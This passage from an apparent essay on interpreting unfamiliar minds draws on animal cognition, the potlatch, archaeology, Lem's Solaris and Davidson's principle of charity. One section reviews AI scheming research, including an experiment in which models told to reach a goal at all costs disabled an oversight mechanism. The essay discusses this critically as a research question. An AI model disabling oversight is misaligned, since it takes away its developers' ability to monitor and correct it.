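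De Waal also uses the preference for simple explanations against the sceptics. Humans and apes are closely related, so if both do the same thing in similar circumstances, it is simpler to assume similar mental processes than to assume that evolution produced the behaviour in two different ways. This argument is reasonable for apes but weaker for wasps, whose ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, and it doesn't apply to a machine with no shared ancestry. De Waal accepts that the inference gets harder with distance, and mentions the star-nosed mole, which finds its way around with 22 fleshy tentacles on its nose.

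One rescue can't show what Binti Jua felt, and no zoo can repeat it. De Waal's advice that researchers treat a human-like interpretation as an idea to test is more useful than the example. Someone who suspects that chimpanzees give false alarms to distract others from stolen food can work out what would distinguish deception from a mistake, and then watch for it. The observer also has to know the species. A grinning rhesus monkey looks happy to a visitor, but rhesus monkeys bare their teeth when they are intimidated.

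### Judging animals against an imaginary human

In *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner describes how observers can follow Morgan's canon and still judge animals against an exaggerated picture of what people do. He calls this mistake "anthropofabulation" because it combines anthropocentrism with people's habit of making up flattering accounts of their own thinking.

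His main example is the long dispute over whether chimpanzees have a "theory of mind", the ability to work out what others see, want or believe. Both sides agree that chimpanzees respond well to what rivals can see when competing for food, but mostly do badly in tasks that require cooperation. Supporters take the first result as evidence of a limited theory of mind. Sceptics such as Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli reply that the animals may only be responding to visible cues, such as the direction of a face, and that a real theory of mind would work in all sorts of situations.

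People can't see one another's thoughts, and they often guess them wrong. Anyone who studies theory of mind, the ability to work out what others are thinking, has to decide how reliable it must be, and in how many situations, before it counts. Buckner argues that sceptics about animal theory of mind set this standard at the best that humans can do. Povinelli, one of the sceptics, has conceded that people rarely think about others' minds in such an abstract way, and usually rely on the same kinds of cue as other animals. By the sceptics' standard, most human social life wouldn't involve a theory of mind.

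Buckner's remedy comes from David Hume, who wrote in the 18th century that if humans and animals share a mental operation, the same explanation should apply to both. Buckner takes this to mean that researchers should be equally sceptical about both. The remedy also requires fair comparisons. A review by the primatologist Christophe Boesch found that many studies had compared children whose parents sat nearby with captive chimpanzees tested by an unfamiliar species using unfamiliar objects.

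The sceptics could answer that they want to know what makes humans special, and a high standard makes sense for that question. Buckner agrees that the question is legitimate, but says that asking it doesn't justify calling the high standard the only "genuine" one. Even if he is right, a fair test could still show that chimpanzees respond only to visible cues.

### Circles in the sand

In 1995 divers off the Japanese island of Amami Ōshima noticed circles in the sand on the seabed. They were about two metres across, with ridges radiating from a flat centre, and for years nobody knew what made them. In 2011 an underwater photographer, Yoji Ookata, saw a male pufferfish little more than 10 centimetres long building one.

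Kawase, Ookata and Ito described in 2013 what the circles are for. A male works for seven to nine days, swimming through the sand and digging channels with his fins. He puts bits of shell on the ridges and gathers fine sand in the middle. Females come to inspect the circle, and if one accepts it, she lays her eggs in the centre. The researchers also tested water flow over a model of the circle and found that the ridges slow it at the centre by about a quarter. The male guards the eggs for several days while the circle falls apart, then builds a new one instead of reusing it.

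An observer who saw only the circle being built and collapsing would see no result from the work. Even the young soon disappear, because they drift away after hatching. People learned the circle's function by watching the animal for long enough to see what other fish did there. They still don't know exactly what attracts the females. It could be the size of the circle, the fine sand or something else.

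The pattern seems to need less planning than a human artist would use. In 2018 Kawase and other researchers filmed the fish and put simple digging rules into a computer simulation. When the simulated fish kept digging inwards from the edge and tended to start where the sand was already low, regular channels appeared without any plan of the finished circle. Morgan's canon works well here because the researchers tested the lower explanation instead of assuming it. The circle is still just as useful if simple rules produce it.

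### Stones at the foot of a tree

Chimpanzees in parts of West Africa repeatedly throw stones at the same trees, and the stones pile up. Hjalmar Kühl and colleagues reported this in 2016. They sampled 34 chimpanzee communities and checked records from 17 established research sites, but found the behaviour in only four populations, in Guinea, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire. Their automatic cameras showed chimpanzees, mostly adult males, picking up a stone near one of these trees, often calling loudly, and then throwing the stone at the trunk, banging it against the tree or tossing it into a hollow.

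The chimpanzees weren't throwing stones to get food, which had been the purpose of nearly all the stone use that people had repeatedly seen in wild chimpanzees. Kühl and colleagues suggested that the throwing might be a version of the males' display of drumming on tree roots with their hands and feet. They also considered whether the heaps of stones might mark places, and compared them to the cairns that people build. Newspapers were especially interested in the possibility that chimpanzees had sacred trees.

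In 2019 Ammie Kalan and colleagues tested part of the drumming idea in Guinea-Bissau by throwing stones at trees and recording the sound. The kinds of tree that chimpanzees used tended to make a lower, longer-lasting sound than other kinds. This fits the idea that the throwing produces a loud signal that carries through the forest. It doesn't explain why other chimpanzees with plenty of stones don't throw them at trees, or why chimpanzees target one suitable tree and not its neighbour. Researchers haven't agreed on an explanation.

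The heap may have no function even if the throwing does. Stones stay where they fall, so animals that return to the same tree will build a pile whether or not they want one. An archaeologist who found the pile after the tree rotted away might well mistake the by-product for the purpose.

### From chimpanzees to language models

Researchers have recently had the same argument about AI. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

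Apes taught sign language at first seemed to do very well. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs from American Sign Language, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace systematically reviewed videos of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, mostly repeated that he wanted an orange. He might have been making signs almost at random until someone gave him what he wanted. Washoe's "water bird" could likewise have been a lucky combination, or separate signs for the water and the bird. Nobody had counted how often her combinations made no sense.

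Summerfield and colleagues fault research on animal language for hype, researchers who were too attached to their animals, a reliance on anecdotes, and the lack of any clear idea of what would count as language. They see similar weaknesses in research on scheming by AI models. In one experiment they describe, researchers told models to achieve a goal at all costs and said that nothing else mattered. The models then read that their developers wanted something different, and some disabled an oversight mechanism. This may show that a model can do this, which matters for safety, but a model that was only following its instructions too literally might do the same. Repeating the experiment without the forceful instruction would help to distinguish scheming from overly literal obedience.

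Human-like language is also weaker evidence in a language model than it would be in an animal. These models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about people who lie and plot. Summerfield and colleagues treat this as one reason models might really learn to scheme. It also means a model can produce a schemer's words without a schemer's aims. The researchers say they want better experiments because the risk deserves to be taken seriously. Their criticism concerns the evidence available by mid-2025, and stronger experiments could answer it.

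Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, worry about the opposite error, underestimating what a system can do. They distinguish performance, how well a system does on a task, from competence, what it could do under ideal conditions. A nervous student, for example, can fail an exam on a subject she knows. Researchers often remember that a model may succeed without the competence being tested, but they are slower to consider that it may have that competence and still fail.

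A researcher can test a language model's grammar by asking it which of two sentences is better English, or by measuring which sentence it treats as more probable. The second method often gives better results because it doesn't also require the model to talk about grammar. In another case, humans did better than language models at following deeply nested sentences, but only the humans had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as the humans or better.

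Millière and Rathkopf also criticise the assumption that a method unlike ours can't show real ability. A model that has only memorised a huge table of sums can't add, because it will fail on any sum that isn't in the table, but a model with a general method can, even if no person would do it that way. Some people object that human thought has to be the standard because it is the only clear example of thought expressed in language. Millière and Rathkopf reply that human abilities are a good place to start looking, but that resembling them shouldn't be a condition of success.

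The two papers are compatible. A test with poor controls can make a model seem to have a plan it lacks or hide an ability it has, and better controls would help with both. The words researchers use may make these mistakes harder to avoid. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, looked at hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms for language models were common and becoming more so. They accept that such terms are often useful, but think the terms can limit which ideas people try, for instance by encouraging the assumption that a model has to reason in ordinary language.

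### Wealth given away and broken

The potlatch is a ceremony of the Indigenous peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast, from southern Alaska to Washington State. The name comes from a word for giving in Chinook Jargon, a trade language of the region. A family invites guests from other groups to mark a marriage, a death, the naming of an heir or a similar event. The ceremony includes speeches, dances and feasts, and the host gives presents to the guests in order of rank. By the late 19th century these often included hundreds of trade blankets, and later hosts also gave flour, sewing machines and boats.

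Some hosts destroyed property too. Among the Kwakwaka'wakw of Vancouver Island and the nearby mainland, a chief might pour valuable fish oil on the fire, or break a "copper", a decorated metal plate shaped like a shield. A rival then had to break a copper of similar value or lose face. In the 1890s, the anthropologist Franz Boas recorded a copper worth 7,500 blankets. According to Boas, somebody could buy up the pieces of a broken copper and rivet them together, and it might then be worth more than before.

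Canadian officials and missionaries saw the potlatch as waste. Gilbert Sproat, who helped lay out the reserves in British Columbia, complained in 1879 that people could never build up property or become industrious while they kept up the custom. Parliament banned it from 1885, with a punishment of two to six months in prison. A judge refused to apply the law in 1889 because it was too vague, so Parliament rewrote it to cover ceremonies at which people gave away goods.

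The best-known prosecution followed a large potlatch that Dan Cranmer held on Village Island at Christmas in 1921. Police charged 45 people. About twenty went to prison, and others avoided prison because their communities handed over their masks, coppers and other ceremonial property. The government agent sold some of it to an American collector and sent most of the rest to museums. Families continued to hold potlatches in secret, and some delivered the presents door to door so they would look like ordinary gifts. Canada dropped the ban from its law in 1951.

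The giving had several functions for the hosts. A family that claimed a name, a dance or the right to a fishing place announced the claim in front of its guests as witnesses, who accepted it by taking presents and agreed to remember it. In a society without written records, this served many of the functions of a land registry and a court. Rank also depended on the giving, because an heir who had never given a potlatch had not properly taken up his position.

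The potlatch also involved debt. Maquinna, a Nuu-chah-nulth chief, explained this in a Victoria newspaper in 1896 by comparing the potlatch to a bank he had seen in the city. White people left their money there and later got it back with interest. His people had no bank, so they gave their wealth to others, who later returned it with interest. Boas described the system in similar terms. Helen Codere argued in 1950 that Boas had confused potlatch gifts with the loans that helped fund them. A man often lent blankets at interest to collect enough for a potlatch, but the presents he gave there were not such loans.

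When Boas visited in 1886, a Kwakwaka'wakw chief told him that a strict law required his people to dance and to share their property, and asked whether white people would like to be told to live as the Indians did. Some Indigenous converts to Christianity, however, supported the ban. Dan Cranmer's daughter, the anthropologist Gloria Cranmer Webster, later helped recover the confiscated objects. Many of them are now at the U'mista Cultural Centre in Alert Bay, which opened in 1980.

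Officials who called the potlatch wasteful made the same mistake as Lem's Engineer made about the factory. Some outsiders also viewed the chiefs as he viewed the factory's makers. In 1934 the anthropologist Ruth Benedict described the chiefs' rivalry as megalomania. But many officials understood that the potlatch supported a system of rank and property that competed with the one they wanted to impose. This gave them a reason to suppress it, so a better interpretation would not necessarily have changed the policy.

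Early anthropologists also observed the potlatch at an unusual time. European diseases had killed most of the Kwakwaka'wakw, leaving more ranked positions than people to fill them, so more people could compete. Wages and trade had made blankets plentiful. Codere showed that potlatches grew enormously during this period, so the contests that made the custom famous were partly a result of contact with Europeans.

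Observers can also go too far the other way and find a use for everything. In the 1960s some anthropologists proposed that the potlatch moved food from villages with a good catch to villages that were short of it. Philip Drucker and Robert Heizer replied that there was little evidence of such shortages or of potlatches relieving them. A broken copper can also be a costly signal, like a peacock's tail, but that would not explain why people needed witnesses to a marriage. The hosts' own accounts explain more of the details than either theory, which is a good reason to start with what people say about themselves. Philosophers defend a more general version of this approach as the principle of charity.

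### "Probably ritual"

Archaeologists usually can't ask the people who made an object what it was for. They have an old joke that if you can't tell what something was for, you call it ritual. In David Macaulay's comic book *Motel of the Mysteries* (1979), an archaeologist of the far future digs up an American motel and decides that the toilet seat was a sacred collar. Real archaeologists have a similar problem with Roman dodecahedra, which are hollow bronze objects with 12 faces and a hole of a different size in each. They have found more than a hundred, all in the north-western part of the empire, and no Roman text mentions them. People have suggested that they were candle holders, measuring instruments or religious objects.

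The archaeologist Joanna Brück argued in her 1999 article *Ritual and Rationality* that archaeologists recognise ritual mainly by its lack of a practical purpose, and that they judge what is practical by modern Western standards. Many societies don't separate ritual from practical action. Her examples came from Bronze Age settlements in southern England, where people had buried whole pots, grinding stones, animals and human bones in pits and near the entrances of houses. If the inhabitants believed that a good harvest depended on treating such things properly, burying a grinding stone was as practical to them as spreading manure, and calling it ritual would hide their reasoning.

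This is a strong argument against using "ritual" to mean "useless", but archaeologists can still use the word for formal, repeated behaviour, whatever its purpose, and then test whether it applies. J. D. Hill did this in the 1990s with Iron Age pits in southern England. If people were only throwing out rubbish, the pits should contain a fairly random mixture of what was lying around. Hill found that some pits contained combinations, such as complete animals with particular kinds of object, that ordinary rubbish disposal would not easily explain. These combinations show that people chose what to put in, but not what they hoped to achieve.

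Richard Bradley has argued that ritual in prehistoric Europe often grew out of ordinary domestic work, so a single object or building could serve both. He points to the stone granaries of Galicia, in north-west Spain, which farmers built on pillars to keep out rats. Many have a cross on the roof, and from a distance they look like small chapels.

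## Could an alien mind be beyond human understanding?

Archaeologists can't say what Roman dodecahedra were for, but they know that human beings made them, and they know a good deal about human hands, hunger and money. An observer of an alien mind couldn't count on any such knowledge. Some writers conclude that people might never understand such a mind, or might not even recognise it as one. Others think that anything able to solve problems would have to share some human ideas. The philosopher Donald Davidson went further and doubted that anyone could have grounds for calling something a mind if they couldn't interpret it at all.

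### An ocean that builds

Two years after *Eden*, Lem published the pessimists' best-known example. *Solaris* (1961) is set above a planet whose only inhabitant is an ocean of jelly-like material weighing about 700 billion tons. The planet circles two suns, and their changing pull ought to drag it into one of them within a couple of million years. But its orbit stays stable because the ocean corrects it. The ocean therefore seems to have at least one goal that people can identify, although they have no idea how it achieves that goal.

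The scientists, who call themselves Solarists, have agreed on little else. The biologists among the first explorers thought the ocean was a single monstrous, primitive cell, while the physicists thought it must be extraordinarily advanced to control an orbit. *Lem's Solaris and the Human Mental Ceiling* (Miller, 2019) attributes this split to their training, which led each profession to interpret the ocean in its own terms.

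Symmetriads are the most elaborate things the ocean makes. Tens of square miles of its surface turn glassy, swell into a huge ball and split open. Pillars, vaults and galleries grow inside until the structure has two halves that mirror each other in every detail. Even the smallest stands half a mile high as it starts to sink. Within two or three hours, waves close in from all sides and it collapses and dissolves. No two symmetriads are alike, but all form and collapse in this way. The Solarists have more than 90,000 reels of film of them, but nobody answers when a schoolgirl touring their institute asks what it is all for.

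One theory among the Solarists was that a symmetriad is a computer, because its finished structure corresponds to an extremely complicated equation, but too many observations contradicted this. They have similar trouble explaining "mimoids", growths that produce giant copies of nearby objects. Giese thought that mimoids develop towards perfection, but Uyvens, who knew the same sequence of events, thought that its last stage, the copying, was a kind of decay.

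Experiments don't settle the arguments, because the ocean never reacts the same way twice. For the first two years it copied parts of the instruments people lowered into it, and then it ignored them. Kris Kelvin, the psychologist who narrates the novel, thinks 78 years of research haven't produced a single indisputable conclusion.

Geier (1992), in *Stanislaw Lem's Fantastic Ocean*, argues that the schoolgirl's question has no answer. He follows the psychologist Klaus Holzkamp, who held that objects such as hammers have meaning for people because human work has shaped them to meet human needs. No human work went into the ocean, so Geier concludes that it can't mean anything to the people who study it. But no human work goes into a spider's web either, and people know what the web is for. Geier's argument shows that the ocean has no human purpose, but not whether it has purposes of its own.

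Culture.pl's *Lem's anti-contact story* blames the Solarists' defeat on human culture and mentality, because people see only what they expect to see. In the novel, an eccentric called Grastrom takes this idea to its extreme. He claims that even the theory of relativity bears the marks of the human body and senses, so contact with any non-human civilisation is impossible. But an idea that starts from human senses can still apply beyond them, as relativity does when it correctly predicts effects that nobody could see or feel.

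Lem took no side on whether the ocean has a mind. In a 2002 note on his official website, Lem.pl, he wrote that people shouldn't call it "thinking" or "non-thinking", although it was certainly active and did some things voluntarily. He had wanted to describe an encounter with something that plainly exists but nobody can reduce to human concepts.

### A letter that may have no sender

In *Solaris*, people can't find the reasons for the behaviour they observe, while in *His Master's Voice* (1968) they can't establish whether anybody sent what looks like a message. *Voice of the (SF) Master* (Ćirković, 2021) describes the latter's plot, in which a stream of neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, turns out to carry a signal that repeats every 416 hours. The signal comes from the direction of the star Procyon. The mathematician Peter Hogarth tells the story of a top-secret project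 that tried to decode it and failed.

The signal has been arriving for a billion years or more, so nobody aimed it at human beings in particular. It also promotes complex biochemical reactions, and the scientists wonder whether it helped life begin on Earth. Even if it did, that doesn't necessarily mean a sender wanted life to exist, since sunlight also helps life without anyone sending it. Late in the book, the researchers hear three radical new hypotheses, one of which explains the signal by natural astrophysical processes alone.

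Readers disagree about how much the project finds out. Kirkus Reviews says that Hogarth demonstrates that the signal is a message, while EBSCO's summary says that the scientists learned nothing certain about the communication, if it was one. Ćirković also sees a very real possibility that the signal has no author. This seems the safer reading, because Hogarth's proof concerns the signal's mathematical structure, which many things have without having an author.

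### Earthbound concepts

In *The Anthropocentric Predicament and the Search for Extra-terrestrial Intelligence* (1998), the philosopher Lee Werth claims that human concepts are "hopelessly 'earthbound'". He combines evolutionary biology with ideas from Immanuel Kant and Friedrich Nietzsche. Kant held that people can experience the world only through their own forms of space, time and causality, and Nietzsche thought that concepts survive because they are useful to the creatures that have them. If evolution produced those forms and concepts, a different evolutionary history would produce different ones. Werth concludes that people won't recognise an alien intelligence unless evolution on its planet happened to repeat the history of life on Earth.

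Octopuses make it hard to accept Werth's claim that people will fail to recognise alien intelligence. Their ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, and much of their nervous system is in their arms, but people who watch an octopus open a jar easily recognise that it is clever. Werth could reply that octopuses still share our planet, our chemistry and the first few billion years of our history. That is true, so nobody has tested his claim on a case that is different enough. But to show that people will fail, he needs more than the possibility that they might.

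In a 1985 essay on extraterrestrial science, Nicholas Rescher argued that a science depends on its makers' senses, needs and interests as well as on the laws of nature. He was replying to optimists, who often say that because aliens live in the same universe under the same laws, their science must end up resembling ours. Rescher imagined jellyfish-like creatures in a soupy sea, with few solid objects to count or measure. Their mathematics might compare amounts without using numbers, and their geometry might deal with how shapes stretch and join instead of with lengths and angles.

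Such creatures might answer our questions differently, but Rescher thought they might also ask different ones. Asking a question requires the right concepts. In an example Rescher used elsewhere, Isaac Newton couldn't have wondered whether plutonium is radioactive, because he had no concept of plutonium or radioactivity. Giving him a list of answers about plutonium wouldn't have helped. Likewise, people who ask what a symmetriad is for may be relying on a concept of purpose that doesn't apply to what the ocean is doing.

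Newton's example also supports the opposite view. A modern physicist could teach him about plutonium by starting with things he already knew. It would take years, but he could learn it with the brain he had. Rescher's argument shows that alien science could seem very strange at first, but he would need a further argument about the limits of human learning to show that people could never learn it.

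### What any problem-solver might discover

Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in an essay in the same 1985 collection as Rescher's. He thought that people could communicate with aliens because every problem-solver has limited time, space and materials. A creature with these limits can't try everything, so it has to represent objects and causes, break large goals into smaller ones, remember what worked, and decide which goal to pursue first.

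Minsky also thought that some ideas are so much simpler than their rivals that almost any search will come across them. He and his student Daniel Bobrow had tried to study this by writing out the simplest computer programs, one after another, in the form Alan Turing devised in 1936. The first few thousand did only a few kinds of thing. Some stopped, many erased their data, and most got stuck in loops. The few that did anything more interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols one longer.

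If even a blind search through simple programs finds counting before anything comparable, an alien that evolved by trial and error would probably find it too. Minsky argued that no slightly different arithmetic exists for aliens to find instead. Changing one fact about whole numbers, for instance by leaving out 15, requires awkward exceptions throughout arithmetic.

The experiment is suggestive, but Turing's format was a human choice. Programs written in it work on separate symbols, one step at a time, which suits counting. Rescher's jellyfish might start from something continuous, such as currents, and simple continuous processes might favour other ideas. Minsky's point about scarcity is stronger because it doesn't depend on a notation.

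Even scarcity may not constrain every mind equally. In Lem's *Solaris*, the ocean has no rivals or predators, and it opens a deep funnel in itself to let a foreign object through. One of the novel's fictional scientists estimates that this takes 10¹⁹ ergs, about as much energy as 240 tonnes of TNT. A being with that much energy might never need to choose between goals. But the ocean can still keep its planet in only one orbit at a time, and it has a limited amount of material to do it with.

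Rescher and Minsky disagree less than they appear to. Minsky's argument is about the tools any mind would need to reach its goals, and much less about the goals themselves. The builders of the factory in *Eden* could have had exactly our arithmetic, and the crew could have checked every measurement in the building against it without learning what the black objects were for.

### Charity towards strangers

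In essays from the 1970s, Davidson began by asking how any person understands another. He imagined an interpreter who hears an unknown language and has no dictionary. The interpreter can notice which sentences a speaker accepts as true and what is happening at the time. But a speaker accepts a sentence because of what it means and what he or she believes, and the interpreter knows neither. If somebody says "gavo" whenever it rains, the word may mean "it's raining", or it may mean "it's sunny" and the speaker is always wrong about the weather.

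The interpreter can start only by assuming that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. In Davidson's example, a friend with good eyesight looks at a nearby ketch and calls it a handsome yawl. Ketches and yawls are sailing boats that differ mainly in where the smaller mast stands. The friend may be mistaken about the boat, or may use the word "yawl" differently. Interpreters constantly make small adjustments to what they take words to mean, so that the beliefs they attribute to other people are reasonable.

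Davidson holds that interpreters must be charitable, assuming that a creature's beliefs are mostly right, because a mistake is only possible against a background of such beliefs. If somebody seems to believe that yawls have no masts, don't float and grow on trees, nothing connects those beliefs to yawls, so they aren't mistaken beliefs about yawls. An interpretation that makes a creature wrong about nearly everything has therefore failed. Interpreters can't discover from a creature's behaviour that charity is justified, because they must assume it before the behaviour can count as evidence of any particular belief, just as people need prior assumptions to infer a reward function.

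Richard Grandy proposed a different rule in 1973, the principle of humanity, under which an interpreter should assume that the other's beliefs, desires and surroundings are related in a pattern as similar as possible to the interpreter's own. In Grandy's example, a man called Paul has just arrived at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man Paul can see is not a philosopher and is drinking water from a martini glass. A philosopher is drinking the party's only martini in the garden, out of Paul's sight. An interpreter who tried only to make Paul right would decide that he meant the man in the garden. Grandy's principle leads to the sensible reading, that Paul means the man in front of him and has made a mistake anybody might have made.

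This is a better rule for interpreting the factory in *Eden*. It allows for mistakes that people could also have made, so an observer can consider a bad theory, an abandoned plan and an official cover-up, which is roughly what the doubler describes. An observer who insisted that the builders were right would have to find some benefit in the melting. But the principle works there because doublers are fairly like people. It would help an observer of the ocean much less, since nobody knows what mistakes a human being would make if they were a solitary ocean on a planet with two suns.

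### Does the ocean have a mind?

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson argued that any evidence that some activity can't be interpreted is also evidence that the activity isn't speech. He considered an obvious objection. Suppose people can translate Saturnian, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. A Saturnian might then be able to tell us that the Plutonians are talking. Davidson replied that we would have to wonder whether we had translated the Saturnian word for "translating" correctly.

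Applied to minds in general, the argument supports the claim that nobody could *identify* a mind that was wholly unintelligible to them. The claim that no such mind exists needs a further premise, that there is nothing more to having a mind than being open to interpretation. Davidson came close to accepting this premise when he wrote in 1983 that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meanings and beliefs is all there is to learn. But a fully informed interpreter needn't be human. If each of the ocean's thoughts took a thousand years, or if following one meant keeping track of a billion movements at once, some better-equipped interpreter might understand the ocean even though people never would. So even on Davidson's theory, the ocean could have a mind that humans could never understand.

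Thomas Nagel made a related objection in 1986. He imagined people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. One of them might argue that the idea of truths none of them could ever understand makes no sense. The others would find this convincing, but any ordinary adult could see that it was wrong. Davidson's defenders can answer that the two groups still share thousands of beliefs, so the adults' minds aren't wholly unintelligible to the nine-year-olds. This reply is fair, but it means Davidson's argument doesn't rule out a mind that shares a few simple beliefs with ours and is otherwise unintelligible to us.

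Davidson separately argued that only a creature that interprets the speech of others can have beliefs, because it needs other speakers to get the idea that a belief can be mistaken. The ocean has nobody to talk to, so by this argument it couldn't think. But the argument also implies that chimpanzees can't think, which few people who study them would accept.

Lem's scientists understand some of what the ocean does, so it doesn't test the case of a wholly unintelligible mind. It keeps its planet in orbit and moves out of the way of aircraft at the speed of sound. When Kelvin finally decides that it thinks, his reason is that it has used the scientists' memories to make copies of people they once knew, so it must have noticed the scientists. This is the kind of interpretation that Davidson described. The structures that nobody understands contribute very little to Kelvin's conclusion.

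According to HiLobrow's *SEMIOPUNK (11)*, Lem said in 1989 that the events on Solaris seem to show "a kind of rational activity" whose meaning is beyond human reach. Davidson's argument challenges Lem's use of "rational". If the word refers to the symmetry and the mathematics, it would also apply to a snowflake. If it refers to the orbit, the aircraft and the copies, then people can understand at least part of the meaning. An observer can justifiably say that a thing with some recognisable goals may also have others that are too strange to recognise, but not that something is certainly thinking when none of its behaviour makes sense.

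Geier notes that Lem faced a similar restriction as a writer. Lem describes the ocean in familiar terms, as a plasma, a brain, a muscle or a mouth, and lets these descriptions contradict one another. He believed that a completely self-contained imaginary world would mean nothing to anyone. So the novel can't show readers a mind with nothing human in it, though it can make them feel that something is beyond their understanding.

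### Which human assumptions are allowed?

If every interpreter has to start with some human assumptions, it matters which ones. Barnouw (1979), in *Science Fiction as a Model for Probabilistic Worlds*, reports that Lem's philosophical book *Summa technologiae* treated the human point of view as unavoidable, but only as a working hypothesis that people should keep questioning. Barnouw also reports Lem's warning that alien reason might be so different that people wouldn't want to call it reason.

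The psychologists Niklas Döbler and Marius Raab (2021) turned a similar idea into a method for what they call exopsychology, the study of how extraterrestrials might think and how people imagine them. They distinguish admissible anthropocentrism, which uses human beings as an example when looking for conditions that any agent would have to meet, from inadmissible anthropocentrism, which infers that aliens will do something from the fact that people do it.

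Anything that changes its planet enough for astronomers to notice must be able to sense its surroundings and act on them, and must have survived long enough to do so. People meet these conditions, but we apply them to aliens because the work would be impossible otherwise. By contrast, Michael Hart's argument that some species would have spread through the galaxy by now is based only on human history, in which people have colonised new territory whenever they could. Even among people, the wish to explore varies a great deal, and behaviour that succeeded on a planet may not succeed between the stars.

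The same test applies to the crew's assumptions in *Eden*. They could safely assume that the factory needed energy and had to get rid of heat. The Engineer's search for a store of finished goods was based only on how factories on Earth operate.

Döbler and Raab also avoid the word "intelligence". Every surviving species has solved the problems of its own life, and people tend to call a solution intelligent when it answers a problem they recognise. On this view, people could judge an alien intelligent only after contact, once they had made sense of what it did, so they could not search for intelligence beforehand. Later work in exopsychology adds that a search can succeed only if the aliens' activity also suits our search methods. Some German-speaking researchers call beings that fail this condition "absolutely strange". Such beings may exist, but searches for technosignatures will not find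 them.

The distinction is hard to apply because people have only one planet from which to learn what is necessary. Exopsychologists have suggested, for instance, that large-scale technology probably requires a social species, since building is much easier when many individuals divide the work and pass on what they know. But this may describe only how small animals like us have to build things, not what the work itself requires. The ocean in Lem's novel *Solaris* does planet-scale engineering alone, and although it is fictional, nothing in the reasoning about social species rules it out.

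That makes the distinction more useful for criticism than for prediction. We can't use it to establish that a condition holds everywhere in the universe, but we can use it to require anyone who makes a claim about aliens to give a reason, other than that humans do it, why the claim would hold for a creature with a different history.

### Would they recognise us?

Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022), in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans*, ask whether an alien intelligence could recognise us, rather than the usual question of whether we could recognise it. They accept the common argument that aliens who reached us would have to be more intelligent than we are, because they would have built better spacecraft. But they point out that it does not follow, as many people assume, that a greater intelligence must be able to understand a lesser one, or even recognise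 it. The greater intelligence might be a different kind of thing altogether, rather than one that contains the lesser as an earlier stage.

Our position has been compared to that of fish. People don't usually look at a fish and see an intelligence like their own, and aliens might look at people in the same way. In that case, our cities, radio signals and equations wouldn't strike them as the work of intelligent beings. Szocik and Abylkasymova suggest an evolutionary reason for this. On one old theory, humans needed intelligence to make up for being born without claws, armour or much strength. Aliens with other advantages might handle the same problems without thinking, and their intelligence might have developed for something else. Szocik and Abylkasymova also draw on feminist philosophers who argue that what people know depends on their place in society. An alien's knowledge would depend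 on a society we know nothing about.

Szocik and Abylkasymova think it would be better for us, on the whole, if aliens didn't recognise us as a civilisation. Some people fear that civilisations destroy one another on sight because each expects the others to do the same, and aliens who didn't see us as a civilisation wouldn't have that motive. They might even protect us as a form of life, much as space agencies try not to contaminate other planets. But they might kill people by accident when they landed, and notice it no more than a driver notices insects on the road. Or they might destroy all life they came across, in case it became dangerous later.

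The argument shows that superior intelligence does not guarantee recognition, but it is less convincing as a description of what would probably happen. Szocik and Abylkasymova themselves treat spacecraft as a sign of the aliens' intelligence. Since the aliens have built spacecraft too, there would have to be some reason why they saw nothing familiar in a rocket. And although people may underrate fish, they don't overlook them. Biologists were curious enough to test whether archerfish could be trained to tell human faces apart, and found that they could.

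*Solaris* has a stranger version of the same idea. At first the ocean's mimoids copy machines, dolls and a carved dog, but never a living thing, as if people mattered less than their equipment. Later the ocean makes human beings, accurate down to their memories, and sends them to the station, where they drive the scientists to despair. In a passage quoted by Geier, one of the scientists doubts that the ocean knows what it has done. He says it is as if people had learned to make a symmetriad, one of the ocean's own structures, and had thrown it into the ocean without knowing what it was for.

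## What should an observer do while the purpose is unknown?

An observer may never find out what something like Lem's ocean is doing, but still has to decide what to look at next and whether to interfere. Both decisions tend to go badly if the observer settles on an explanation too early, as the Engineer in *Eden* did when he called the factory's builders lunatics on the first evening.

### Keeping several explanations going

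The American geologist T. C. Chamberlin described how scientists become attached to their explanations in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses* (1890). A scientist thinks of an explanation for a new fact, applies it to similar facts, and grows fond of it as a parent does of a child. The scientist then notices whatever fits the explanation and overlooks what doesn't. Calling the explanation provisional doesn't help much, because a person can hold it provisionally for years without properly considering any others.

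Chamberlin recommended working out every reasonable explanation at the start, so that the investigator does not favour one. Each explanation suggests something different to check, and several may be true together. In his day people argued over whether rivers, glaciers or a sagging of the Earth's crust had made the basins of the Great Lakes. He thought all three had contributed, and that the task was to find out how much each had. Lem's factory might similarly be a neglected plant with a full store, where the neglect explains the misshapen pieces and the full store explains the melting.

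He wanted people to judge one another in the same way. Children assume that good people do good things and bad people do bad things, and he thought many adults still reasoned in much the same way. He advised people to establish first what somebody did, then consider several possible motives, and withhold judgement if the evidence couldn't distinguish between them.

The method has a drawback, which Chamberlin admitted, that makes it better suited to investigations than to emergencies. Someone who responds to every small piece of evidence may keep changing course, and carrying out a mediocre plan can turn out better than wavering between two good ones.

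*Revisiting Chamberlin* (Elliott and Brook, 2007) connects his idea to a dispute among statisticians. One common approach tests a single default explanation against the data, while another compares several to see which fits best. At the factory, an observer who took "it's broken" as the default and found nothing to contradict it would still not know whether another explanation fitted equally well.

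For the factory, the comparison might start like this:

| Explanation | What the observer should see next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The loop has a hidden function | Its pace follows some outside need, and something goes wrong if it stops | It runs at the same pace with nothing in it |
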